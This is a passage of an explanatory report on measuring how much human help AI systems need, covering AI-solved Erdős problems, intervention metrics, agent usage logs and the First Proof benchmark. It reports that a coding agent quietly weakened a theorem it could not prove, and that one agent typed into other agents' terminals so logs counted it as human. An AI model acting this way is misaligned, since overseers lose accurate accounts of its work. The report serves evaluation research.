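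*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on the site's forum on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had turned it into a formal proof in Lean. Other participants pointed out that the problem was vague and that Barreto might not have solved the version Erdős meant. They agreed to call the proof a partial result and identified the version they thought Erdős had intended. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. It replied that it could, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof.

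The final theorem keeps a and b well below n, which rules out the trivial cases, and proves that there are infinitely many solutions in which the gap is about a constant times log n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), which can be checked one prime p at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 3 is written as 11 in base 2, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice.

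The task is therefore to find an m that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail. For large enough M, not every value in the range fails, so at least one suitable m exists.

Around the time of the second proof, some people believed that it relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant that the AI systems hadn't solved the problem autonomously. Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had supplied such an observation. The mathematician Terence Tao helped to settle the matter by describing the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on the first attempt.

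The community therefore relied on testimony. This was reasonable evidence on the narrow question of whether anyone had supplied a particular idea, especially as the forum thread was public. A direct test would have been to give the systems the clarified problem several times, without the forum discussion, and see how often they proved it.

The feedback people gave is harder to classify. Barreto's request to extend the argument contained no mathematics, so a script could have sent it, and a script could also have passed the argument from GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle. But no script could have worked out what Erdős probably meant, and people on the forum did so only after seeing an answer to the wrong version. People therefore clarified the statement that the two AI systems proved, but apparently gave no hint about how to prove it.

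A forum participant then searched for an earlier solution and found none, but on 11 January the mathematician Carl Pomerance replied that he could get a similar result by modifying an argument he had published in 2015. He soon wrote a note doing so. Tao pointed out that the AI solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly. Feng, Trinh and colleagues, including Barreto, say the proof appears inspired by Pomerance's earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as open but minor, and solvable by known methods. This makes the proof less original, but it doesn't show that anyone helped during the run. A human mathematician who had read Pomerance's paper and adapted its method would still get credit for the new proof.

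### Harness and tools

A harness can greatly change a model's score without anyone intervening. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goal the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text that a model receives at each step. The record of a long puzzle can become too long for a model to take in at once, so parts of it have to be condensed or dropped. If an early discovery about the rules is lost, the model may have to make it again.

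The two scores come from different systems that use the same model, and neither system needed a person to act during the puzzles. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies, since the Standard harness is the same for all of them. The higher score could be used to judge what a complete system can do without people, provided OpenAI designed that system's features for long tasks in general. Features tailored to these puzzles would put some of the designers' reasoning into the harness, and that should count as help.

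Aletheia's harness also contributes much to its results. One component drafts a solution, another looks for flaws and a third revises the draft, until the checking component approves it or the attempts run out. The DeepMind team gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same underlying model without this harness. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the team tested only problems that Aletheia had solved, and Deep Think might have solved some that Aletheia missed. The harness belongs inside the system boundary, even though it improves the results, because it is a general program that works the same way on every problem.

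### Selection among attempts

Selection is easy to overlook because the person doing it may never send the system a message. In the Erdős sweep, mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the relevant areas cut the candidates to 27, which specialists then examined. Without these people, the sweep would have produced 212 answers with no indication of which few were right. But Aletheia's proof for Problem 1051 would have been the same if nobody had graded it, so the team can call the sweep semi-autonomous and the proof essentially autonomous.

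A proof checker could replace some of the graders by rejecting incorrect proofs, but it couldn't have spotted the 50 answers to unintended questions or found solutions in old papers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues say that searching for earlier solutions and working out what the questions were intended to mean took longer than any other step.

Selection was already a problem for Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could modify the heuristics it used to search. Lenat had it design fleets for a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, testing them in simulated battles. He won the national tournament with one of these fleets in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But after every twelve hours or so of running, he had gone through Eurisko's results, removing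 heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding ones he liked. In a 1983 paper on Eurisko, he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40, and said neither could have won alone.

If Lenat was right, Eurisko fails the removal test, unless a fixed program could have taken over his reviews. But the test can't confirm his percentages, because when two contributors are both necessary, removing either one loses the whole result, whatever their shares of the credit.

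People can also select results without coordinating. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes an early 2026 database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which one to two per cent succeeded, mostly on easier ones. If 100 people each make one attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Anyone who succeeds can truthfully report giving no help, but readers who never hear about the failed attempts will greatly overestimate the system's success rate.

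Those rates are probably out of date. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces the 68 problems that Epoch AI tracks, says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques. It makes exceptions for three solutions, including the one for Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture.

### Checking and writing up

Checking an answer after the run doesn't count as help unless the checker also repairs it. The DeepMind team rewrote all of Aletheia's Erdős solutions, correcting minor inaccuracies and keeping the central arguments. The team believes that people should write mathematics papers even when the AI's work is fully correct, because authors have to take responsibility for every claim and attribution. That reason applies whether or not the system needed their help. Experts can find out whether it did by grading the unedited output,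 which the team said it would publish.

Checking whether solutions are original doesn't count as help if the claim is only that Aletheia solved the problems, but people had to do it before anyone could claim that the solutions were new. The team at one stage counted nine of Aletheia's solutions as new. The number fell to five as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reduced it to four after reclassifying Problem 935. These changes didn't affect whether the proofs were correct.

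### How Aletheia's developers divided the credit

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* sorts results into three levels of autonomy. At Level H, people produce the core mathematics and could have supplied the AI's part themselves. At Level C, both contribute something essential. At Level A, the AI produces the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention". These definitions apply a version of the removal test to both people and the AI. The paper separately rates mathematical significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

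The paper that DeepMind describes as free of human intervention is about eigenweights, constants in arithmetic geometry that earlier researchers had calculated only in some cases. The team published a "human-AI interaction card" listing the main exchanges. A person asked Aletheia to calculate the constants for one family of mathematical groups, then for a second and a third, and it answered correctly each time. A fixed list of three questions could have replaced that person, so the Level A rating is reasonable for the calculations. But people still wrote the final paper, and they chose this success from a wider effort that made no autonomous progress on most problems. The paper is therefore good evidence about this calculation, but not about how often Aletheia succeeds.

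The Level C collaboration was a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two directly connected. For its harder result, Aletheia supplied an outline with the main ideas and several key lemmas, while Lee and Seo worked out the details and found some simpler proofs. This is nearly the reverse of the common assumption that the human provides the strategy and the AI fills in the steps. Lee and Seo's work counts as help because Aletheia's outline wasn't a complete proof.

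The team rates the individual Erdős solutions at Level A because people only corrected minor inaccuracies in them. It considers the solution to Problem 1051 a minor novelty and the others negligible. A later paper that generalised Problem 1051 is at Level C because people proved one extension, then strengthened and proved a broader one that Gemini Deep Think had proposed without a rigorous proof. A result can therefore move from essentially autonomous to collaborative when researchers build on it, even if the original proof doesn't change.

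### What the Erdős wiki counts

Tao also set up a public wiki to record AI contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts 57 problems with standalone AI results and 116 with human–AI collaborations in the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026. The wiki classes a result as standalone if human involvement was "non-significant" and nobody has identified comparable work in the literature. Two other categories cover results that also had non-significant human involvement but for which comparable work has been identified. People found that work afterwards for 24 problems and already knew of it for 37.

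The wiki's contributors use "non-significant" for human involvement that they regard as minor, and Jiang and colleagues don't set a threshold for it. The label must allow some involvement, since someone at least had to give the system the problem. A person can do a lot without supplying any of the mathematics, as Barreto did for Problem 728 when he ran two systems, passed one's argument to the other and reported the forum's clarification.

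The figures 57 and 116 don't show that AI works alone about a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues warn that the categories overlap, that the entries mix complete solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, and that the wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried. A result can also change category when someone finds an old paper.

### Whether people reason without help

Mathematicians also learn from teachers, build on published results and rely on referees to find mistakes. If all of this counts as help, no mathematician has ever proved a theorem without help, and it seems unfair to require an AI system to do so.

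One reply is that humanity meets the standard. Nobody outside our species taught people arithmetic, gave them a textbook or refereed their proofs. Language models train on literature that people wrote, so a model that needs this literature depends on outsiders in a way that humanity never has.

The reply is correct about humanity, but it compares thousands of years of work by a whole species with a single system working on a single problem. A closer counterpart would be a large population of AI systems that developed mathematics over many generations without any human text. We don't need to know whether AI could do that to decide whether a system proved one theorem without help. We can say that a mathematician proved something alone even though others educated her, but not if a colleague gave her the key lemma. The removal test applies much the same standard to an AI system.

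Training data still deserves more suspicion than a mathematician's education. A model may have trained on far more of the literature than any person could read, and its developers may not know whether a particular page was included. A mathematician who solved Problem 1089 could usually say whether she had read the 1981 paper. Aletheia's logs record what it looked up during the run, but not whether the remark was in its training data.

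## Measuring how much human help a system needs

Once a judge has decided which contributions count as help, researchers can measure them in several ways. Different measures can rank the same systems in different orders.

### Three systems and 100 tasks

In this invented example, Systems A, B and C attempt the same 100 tasks twice. Nobody intervenes the first time, and A completes 60 tasks correctly, B 70 and C 20. The second time, each system starts afresh but may ask an expert for one hint per task, which takes the expert three minutes. A asks for a hint on the 40 tasks it can't do alone and completes 85 in all. B asks on only five tasks and completes 72. C never asks, so it completes 20 tasks both times and returns wrong answers to the other 80.

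| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success rate | Tasks completed correctly with no intervention ÷ all tasks | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Assisted success rate | Tasks completed correctly when a person may intervene ÷ all tasks | 85% | 72% | 20% |
| Gain from help | Assisted success rate − unaided success rate | 25 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Rescue rate | Tasks that fail alone but succeed with help ÷ tasks that fail alone | 62.5% | 6.7% | 0% |
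| Interventions per task | Interventions ÷ all tasks | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Human minutes per result | Minutes people spend ÷ correct results | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

B has the best unaided success rate, and A has the best assisted one. C scores perfectly on interventions and human time only because it never asks for help, and it fails four out of five tasks. A judge comparing what the systems can do without people should choose B, but a company with an expert on hand might reasonably prefer A.

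The gain from help is hard to interpret by itself. B gains two points, but so would a system that completed 98 of 100 tasks alone and all 100 with hints. That system hardly needs help, whereas B fails 30 tasks alone and completes only two of them with hints. The rescue rate distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show how many tasks a system failed alone.

Even the unaided success rate can mislead, because it depends on the mix of tasks. B might complete all 70 easy tasks and none of the 30 hard ones. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate success rate for each level of task complexity. It then reports the highest level at which the agent's success rate still exceeds a chosen threshold. B's ten-point lead over A could also be due to chance. If each system has made only one unaided attempt per task, the lead has a margin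 of error of about 13 points, so the judge should repeat the runs before ranking the systems.

### When agents may ask for help

*ProSoftArena* (2026), a set of tasks in professional software, includes a test of GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL in the code editor VS Code with three levels of human help. The models worked alone, could ask an expert to carry out a step, or had an expert who watched and took over after serious mistakes.

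| Model and tasks | Success alone | Success when the agent may ask | Success when the expert may take over | Expert's time per task in takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easier tasks | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 seconds |
| GPT-5, harder tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, easier tasks | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 62.4 seconds |

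Neither model asked for help on any of the easier tasks, although GPT-5 failed almost half of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed more than half. Their intervention rates were zero, like System C's. They asked for help about once in every three to five of the harder tasks and gained little. The test was small (the percentages are consistent with 18 easier tasks and 15 harder ones), so each model's gain on the harder tasks may be a single extra success. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

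The takeover results may not show that a few seconds of help can turn a poor agent into a good one. The expert probably did much of the work, so the assisted success rate partly measures the expert's ability. Across all the software in ProSoftArena, a person needs only 14.8 seconds on average to do a whole task at the easier level, and the expert spent slightly longer than that on takeovers for GPT-5. This comparison is rough, because the VS Code tasks may have been longer than average.

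The kind of help matters as well as the amount. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks such as airline bookings, coding and bargaining. It ran the same tasks at five levels of human involvement, from an agent working alone to a person directing it throughout. In the best case, an agent working with a person as an equal partner completed 65.4 per cent of the tasks it had failed alone. Giving the person still more authority often added little and sometimes made the results worse.

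One of their tasks is to move a traveller's booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day, but the traveller doesn't mention the cabin at first. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and failed. It succeeded when it could ask which cabin the traveller wanted. The agent had lacked a preference that it couldn't have worked out by reasoning, yet a rescue rate counts this case the same as one where a person supplies the missing step of a proof.

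*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) avoids this problem in how it scores autonomy. Its rubric doesn't penalise an assistant for asking about something it couldn't have known. The score falls only when the user has to give guidance the assistant shouldn't have needed, for example by correcting the order of steps or redirecting it from a wrong path. Making the same distinction would improve a count of interventions.

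### Interventions and mandatory gates

Developers can change the number of interventions without making a system more capable. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that asks an expert for help after a set number of failures. When the agent had to craft a stone pickaxe, raising this limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30 per cent to 10. Raising it further made the success rate fall sharply. On an easier task, crafting a wooden sword, the agent kept a perfect success rate until the limit went above five. This agent's intervention rate therefore means little without the limit and the success rate.

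*CAX-Agent* (2026) reports both completion and zero-intervention rates for a harness that automates engineering simulations. In 150 runs, the version that used a model to recover from errors had a completion rate of 93 per cent and a zero-intervention rate of 84 per cent. A version that repaired errors with fixed rules scored better on measures of autonomy than one with no repairs, but human raters didn't find its output reliably better.

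For laboratory research, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose counting only the points where work has to stop for a person:

mandatory human-intervention rate = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A mandatory gate is an intervention that the ordinary workflow can't continue without, such as a chemist's check that has to happen before the robots may run a procedure. Setting the initial constraints, watching the experiment, inspecting it afterwards and pressing an emergency stop are not gates if the agent could carry on without them. A consequential decision is one that affects the course of the research, such as which molecule to test or when to stop.

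The ratio helps show how far a laboratory has handed over control, but it is a poor measure of ability. Required approvals raise it even if the chemist never changes anything. A chemist might also volunteer the idea that leads to the successful molecule, and this wouldn't count as a mandatory gate because the agent could have continued without the idea, even though it would have found nothing.

The rate also depends on which decisions the evaluator counts as consequential. An agent that passes two gates while making 20 consequential decisions has a rate of 10 per cent. If another evaluator counts every choice of tool as consequential and finds 200 decisions, the same work has a rate of 1 per cent.

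Li and colleagues recommend a second measure, the share of attempts in which the agent completes a whole cycle of acting and responding to the results with no mandatory gate. This is harder to game than the gate ratio because a system that does nothing would score zero. They also tie any level of autonomy to a stated domain and a minimum reliability. An agent can still complete the cycle and choose a useless molecule, so evaluators need a separate measure of the quality of its results.

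### How an assisted evaluation would work

Feng and colleagues proposed the assisted evaluation to find the least human involvement an agent needs to succeed. The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and a threshold T, such as 80 per cent correct. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches T, it is at Level 5, where the user only observes.

If the agent falls short of the threshold T, a standby user joins the next round but does only what a Level 4 user would, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user also gives feedback and general direction, as a Level 3 consultant would. At Level 2 the user can take on parts of the task, and at Level 1 the user runs the work. The rounds stop when the agent reaches T.

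Throughout, the user records each involvement, in an automatic log if the user is another AI or in a diary if it is a person. The evaluator then compares the record of the successful round with the descriptions of the five levels and assigns the level that fits. An agent could need five rounds to reach Level 1, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down.

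No one appears to have published a full run of this procedure. Lassiter and Bent were still passing on the recommendation to measure how much involvement an agent requests in September 2026. HAS-Bench comes closest. It runs the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement, but it doesn't search for the least involvement that reaches a threshold. In a study of supply chains, *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) set the level of involvement in advance by instructing an agent to treat its user as a collaborator, a consultant and so on, so it didn't measure how much help the agent needed.

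The procedure is a clear improvement on counting interventions, because it ties the amount of help to a success rate. But the result depends heavily on the threshold T, and raising T can reverse the ranking of two systems. At 70 per cent, System B meets the threshold without help and is at Level 5, while System A needs hints and is probably at Level 3. At 80 per cent, A still meets the threshold with hints, but B's success rate is only 72 per cent. B's user would have to do some of the tasks, which puts B at Level 2 or lower.

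Repeated rounds also give the agent extra chances to reach a target score by luck. An agent that gets 75 per cent of tasks right has about a 41 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 per cent on a set of 20. Over three rounds, its chance of doing so at least once is about 80 per cent, even if the user's help is worthless. The evaluator would then credit the help for a lucky round. Running the agent alone for the same number of rounds would show how often it reaches the target without help. It would also be sensible to use a new user in each round, since someone who has watched the agent fail at a task will know better what to say next time.

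Feng and colleagues also leave it unclear what the user should do if the agent never asks for help. They describe a user who assists on request, but they also tell the user to become more involved in each round. A user who waits for requests will never raise the score of a silent agent like System C. Stepping in uninvited may raise it a lot, but then the evaluation measures how well the user spots errors as well as how much help the agent needs.

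### What records of everyday use can show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies ordinary use instead of a test. It analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public interface for developers. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the developer interface it could see only individual tool calls (single actions such as running a program). Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the records, so Anthropic's model Claude classified them.

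To measure uninterrupted work, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

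Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking every action beforehand and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

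Unlike the silent models in ProSoftArena, Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic can't tell whether it asked at the right moments. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of stops. Another 12 per cent were to request passwords or other access. When people interrupted the agent, they did so to correct it or supply technical context 32 per cent of the time.

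These figures mix ability with trust because a long turn requires both an agent that can keep working and a user who leaves it alone. Suppose two people give the same agent the same hour-long job. One interrupts every few minutes with new instructions, while the other goes to lunch. The second person's log shows a much longer turn, but the agent is no more able. Turn length can even move in the wrong direction. A faster model finishes sooner, and an agent stuck in a loop can run for an hour. (Turn length also differs from a time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a skilled person.)

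People also choose which tasks to hand over. As they come to trust an agent, they may give it harder work and have to correct it more often, so the intervention rate could rise even as the agent improves. On the developer interface, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are thousands of them, so the lower figure doesn't mean that writing a compiler needs less help than editing a line of code.

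Anthropic argues that its models could work with less supervision than they get. One reason it gives is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release. That suggests that trust and habit played a part, but people adopt new models gradually, which would also smooth out the effect of a jump in ability.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from its own staff, and it at least measures both success and human help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and the staff may have become better at writing instructions.

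Conversation logs show how involved a person was, but not how much help the system needed. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) tries to infer need from logs by sorting 250,000 conversations into levels of human involvement. One level is for agents that need continuous human involvement to function, and another is for partnerships that outperform either the person or the AI alone. Checking whether a conversation belongs in either level would require running the task again without the person.

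### What people did in two long projects

Detailed records of single projects are less representative, but they show what the interventions were. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code and the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The stage rewrites each program so that every intermediate result has a name. Human experts had already spent several months proving a closely related stage correct, and Claude Code had their 5,300-line proof as a template. It produced about 7,800 lines in roughly four days.

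The logs contain 114 human prompts and 6,538 tool uses over 62.6 hours of activity. That is an average of one prompt every 33 minutes, but the rate varied widely. On the first day, the agent worked for over four hours on a single prompt. On the last day, it received 50 prompts, mostly about an obstacle in an additional theorem that it never proved. Some of these prompts asked the agent to explain the obstacle or provide a counterexample for the paper, so the agent was helping the person.

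Many other prompts were as simple as "Carry on please", which a script could have sent. Paraskevopoulou also told the agent to fill the gaps inside the main proof before turning to the helper lemmas, an order that worked well. Sometimes the software asked for permission to do routine things it was already allowed to do, and work stopped until someone responded. Any count of interventions would include these responses, but they were needed only because of the interface.

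A few prompts contained real mathematics. A person had to point out that the agent's first version of the main theorem didn't cover the code that might run next, so it couldn't be used to join proofs about parts of a program. Later the agent got stuck on a list in which the same variable could appear twice. Paraskevopoulou suggested that repeated variables must always have matching values, and outlined how to prove it. Under the removal test, this idea would count as help, even though it was only one of 114 prompts.

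The most worrying episode began without an intervention, when the agent couldn't prove the additional theorem and quietly removed a condition from the statement, proving something weaker. Rocq accepted the proof, and the change was noticed only during work on the final theorems. If nobody had noticed, the project would have had fewer interventions and a worse result. A low intervention count can therefore mean that the supervisor wasn't paying attention.

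Paraskevopoulou describes the proof as done "without human proof writing". This is very nearly true, though a person fixed two commands by hand near the end. Because people supervised the agent between other jobs, nobody logged their hours, and the human time per result is unknown.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey directed a group of AI agents that formalised known theorems in Lean and designed a computer chip. He kept a log of his own involvement, which came to 37 hours and 21 minutes of the last 4.86 days (116 hours and 40 minutes) of the main campaign, or 32 per cent of the time, nights included. This total counts gaps of up to 20 minutes between his messages, so it reflects how long he was present more than how long he was paying attention.

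His first estimate was about seven hours higher. An audit then found that one agent had been typing messages into the other agents' terminals, and the logs had recorded those messages as human. Anyone who measures human time from logs could overcount or undercount it in a similar way.

The human time per result depends on what counts as a result. During the measured period, the agents saved 1,376 sets of changes and added 56,951 lines of Lean, so Hickey spent about 1.6 minutes per set of changes, or 2.4 seconds per line. The human time spent on the project's main theorems can't be calculated from these figures, because all of those theorems were finished before the measured period began.

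Hickey also recorded how much work the agents did while he sent no messages. In the mathematics part of the project, 43 per cent of the saved changes were made during periods of at least an hour without a message from him, and 8.8 per cent during periods of at least eight hours. The longest such period with any saved work lasted almost 21 hours. He points out that he and the agents had settled the designs beforehand, so the agents were carrying out existing plans. Over the campaign he held 20 meetings with the agents to rule on major decisions, and he vetoed one design. Measures of time don't capture the effect of a veto, which takes a minute or two but can redirect weeks of work.

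Hickey, the sole author, is reporting on his own project. He wants to show that one person can direct a lot of machine work, and he acknowledges that a smaller figure for human time helps his case. He therefore subtracted time only when he could prove from the logs that a machine had typed the messages. That rule and the published correction make his figures more credible than an unsupported estimate. But his own agents carried out the audit, and people outside the project would need to apply his rules to the logs to confirm the total.

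### What a report of self-sufficiency should state

A report should lead with the system's unaided success rate on tasks and over a period that the testers set in advance. It should also give the number of attempts, including every failed one. Without the success rate, readers can't tell from an intervention count whether a system is capable or fails silently.

An assisted success rate is worth reporting alongside the unaided rate if both come from the same tasks. Readers need to know who helped, how expert the helpers were, whether they waited to be asked, and whether they could do parts of the work themselves. The testers should also repeat the unaided runs, because a system may succeed on a second attempt even without help.

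Researchers should report interventions by kind as well as in total, because a single mathematical idea may matter more than a hundred approvals. Most of the interventions in the logs above fall into five kinds.

| Kind of intervention | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approving a routine command | Report separately, and repeat the test with approvals switched off |
| Continuation | Telling a stopped agent to carry on | Automate it, using the same message for every task |
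| Missing information | Saying which cabin a traveller wants | Put it in the task description from the start |
| Correction | Pointing out that a theorem lacks a condition | Count as help |
| New idea | Suggesting why repeated variables must match | Count as help |

Someone who didn't build the system should do the sorting, or at least check a sample, and the developer should publish the log. The developer should also report separately the hours people spent preparing the task, intervening during the run and checking the result, and state the rule for counting gaps.

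A report on System B could give its main results in two sentences. B completed 70 of 100 tasks in one attempt each, with no interventions. When an expert was available to give one hint per task, B asked for help five times, used 15 minutes of the expert's time and completed 72 tasks.

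## Running a test that keeps people out: the First Proof benchmark

A report like the one on System B depends on the testers' word that nobody intervened. Outsiders can rarely confirm this when a system's developers run the test. First Proof, a project that 11 mathematicians launched in February 2026, addressed this problem by taking over the testing. It held three rounds that year, each with ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published.

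### February: an open challenge

Abouzaid and colleagues published the first ten questions in early February and kept their own proofs, none longer than five pages, encrypted for about a week. Anyone could enter with any system. The rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI, but the organisers didn't check how entrants used their systems or formally grade the answers. The organisers also tried the questions on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, these models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts accepted only two.

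OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. Its staff suggested strategies for the model to retry, chose among its attempts, and passed proofs between it and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the model could solve two of the problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. The entry therefore combined results from several versions of the model, and it isn't clear how many of the five any single version could have solved. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

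The host of the blog Silicon Reckoner wrote that the suggestions to retry strategies broke the project's rules, in an introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by the organiser Tamara Kolda. The strategies had come from the model, and people had only told it to retry them. But a mathematician with several failed attempts may find it hard to tell which one deserves more work, and a person who knows can save a lot of searching. The removal test would show how much the suggestions mattered, but nobody outside OpenAI could run it because the company hadn't released the model. OpenAI published examples meant to simulate what its staff had typed, but these don't show how often people stepped in or what would have happened if they hadn't.

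A correct proof also couldn't show whether it came from a very capable model or from a weaker one with expert help. OpenAI estimated that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week, which was how long entrants had. Some entries were even harder to judge. Scientific American reported that several seemed to come from week-long conversations with AI systems, which mathematicians had then checked.

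### June: how the organisers took over

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round whose conditions excluded private systems. Each entry had to be code that called models publicly available by 28 May. The code had to take all ten problems and return its answers within 24 hours, with no further contact. Developers also had to let First Proof publish the code, answers and logs. The organisers accepted four systems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent because nobody could independently rule out human help.

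Mathematicians from various fields contributed the problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system beforehand unless its provider kept no record of the conversation. They also agreed not to work for AI companies until the end of September. Before the test, each wrote a statement about how new the argument was, how the proof worked and how hard the problem had been.

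In April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Because this screening removed problems with easy answers, the success rates probably understate how many ordinary lemmas the systems could prove.

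First Proof ran the test from 28 May to 1 June on machines it rented from a cloud provider. For each system, the operator started a new machine, copied in the code and the problems, and launched a script. The system could use the internet to call its models and download some papers, but only the operator could connect to the machine from outside. Once the system finished or 24 hours passed, the operator collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down.

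Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of these systems "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February. One remaining gap is that the models run on companies' servers, which First Proof can't inspect. To cheat this way, a company would have to intercept the problems and have experts solve them within a day, which is much less plausible than someone giving a model a few helpful prompts over a week.

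Thirty specialists met at Harvard in early June to grade the answers. The organisers gave each answer a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written it. Two or three referees read each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings counted as passes. A gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fill it and wouldn't need to check the correction. A correct proof could pass even if its writing and citations were poor.

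Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

### What the June systems could and couldn't prove

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
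| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours, plus one retry |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) | 7.8 hours |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The first three systems used the same main model, so the differences between them come largely from their harnesses. ProofCouncil passed on one more problem than the plain model, at 27 times the cost. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and passed on the same five problems.

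Technical faults affected these scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because the harness stopped after repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers think it would plausibly have produced a flawless answer otherwise. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same problem with an answer from a separate retry. Allowing every system such a retry might have put ProofCouncil two problems ahead instead of one. Momus's developers reported that timing faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so its low score may be partly due to faulty software.

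The best answer was ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, which concerns an equation for a quantity that changes over time under random noise. The contributors took four to five weeks to prove that the equation has at most one stable long-run distribution. ProofCouncil's proof was different, cost $313, and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

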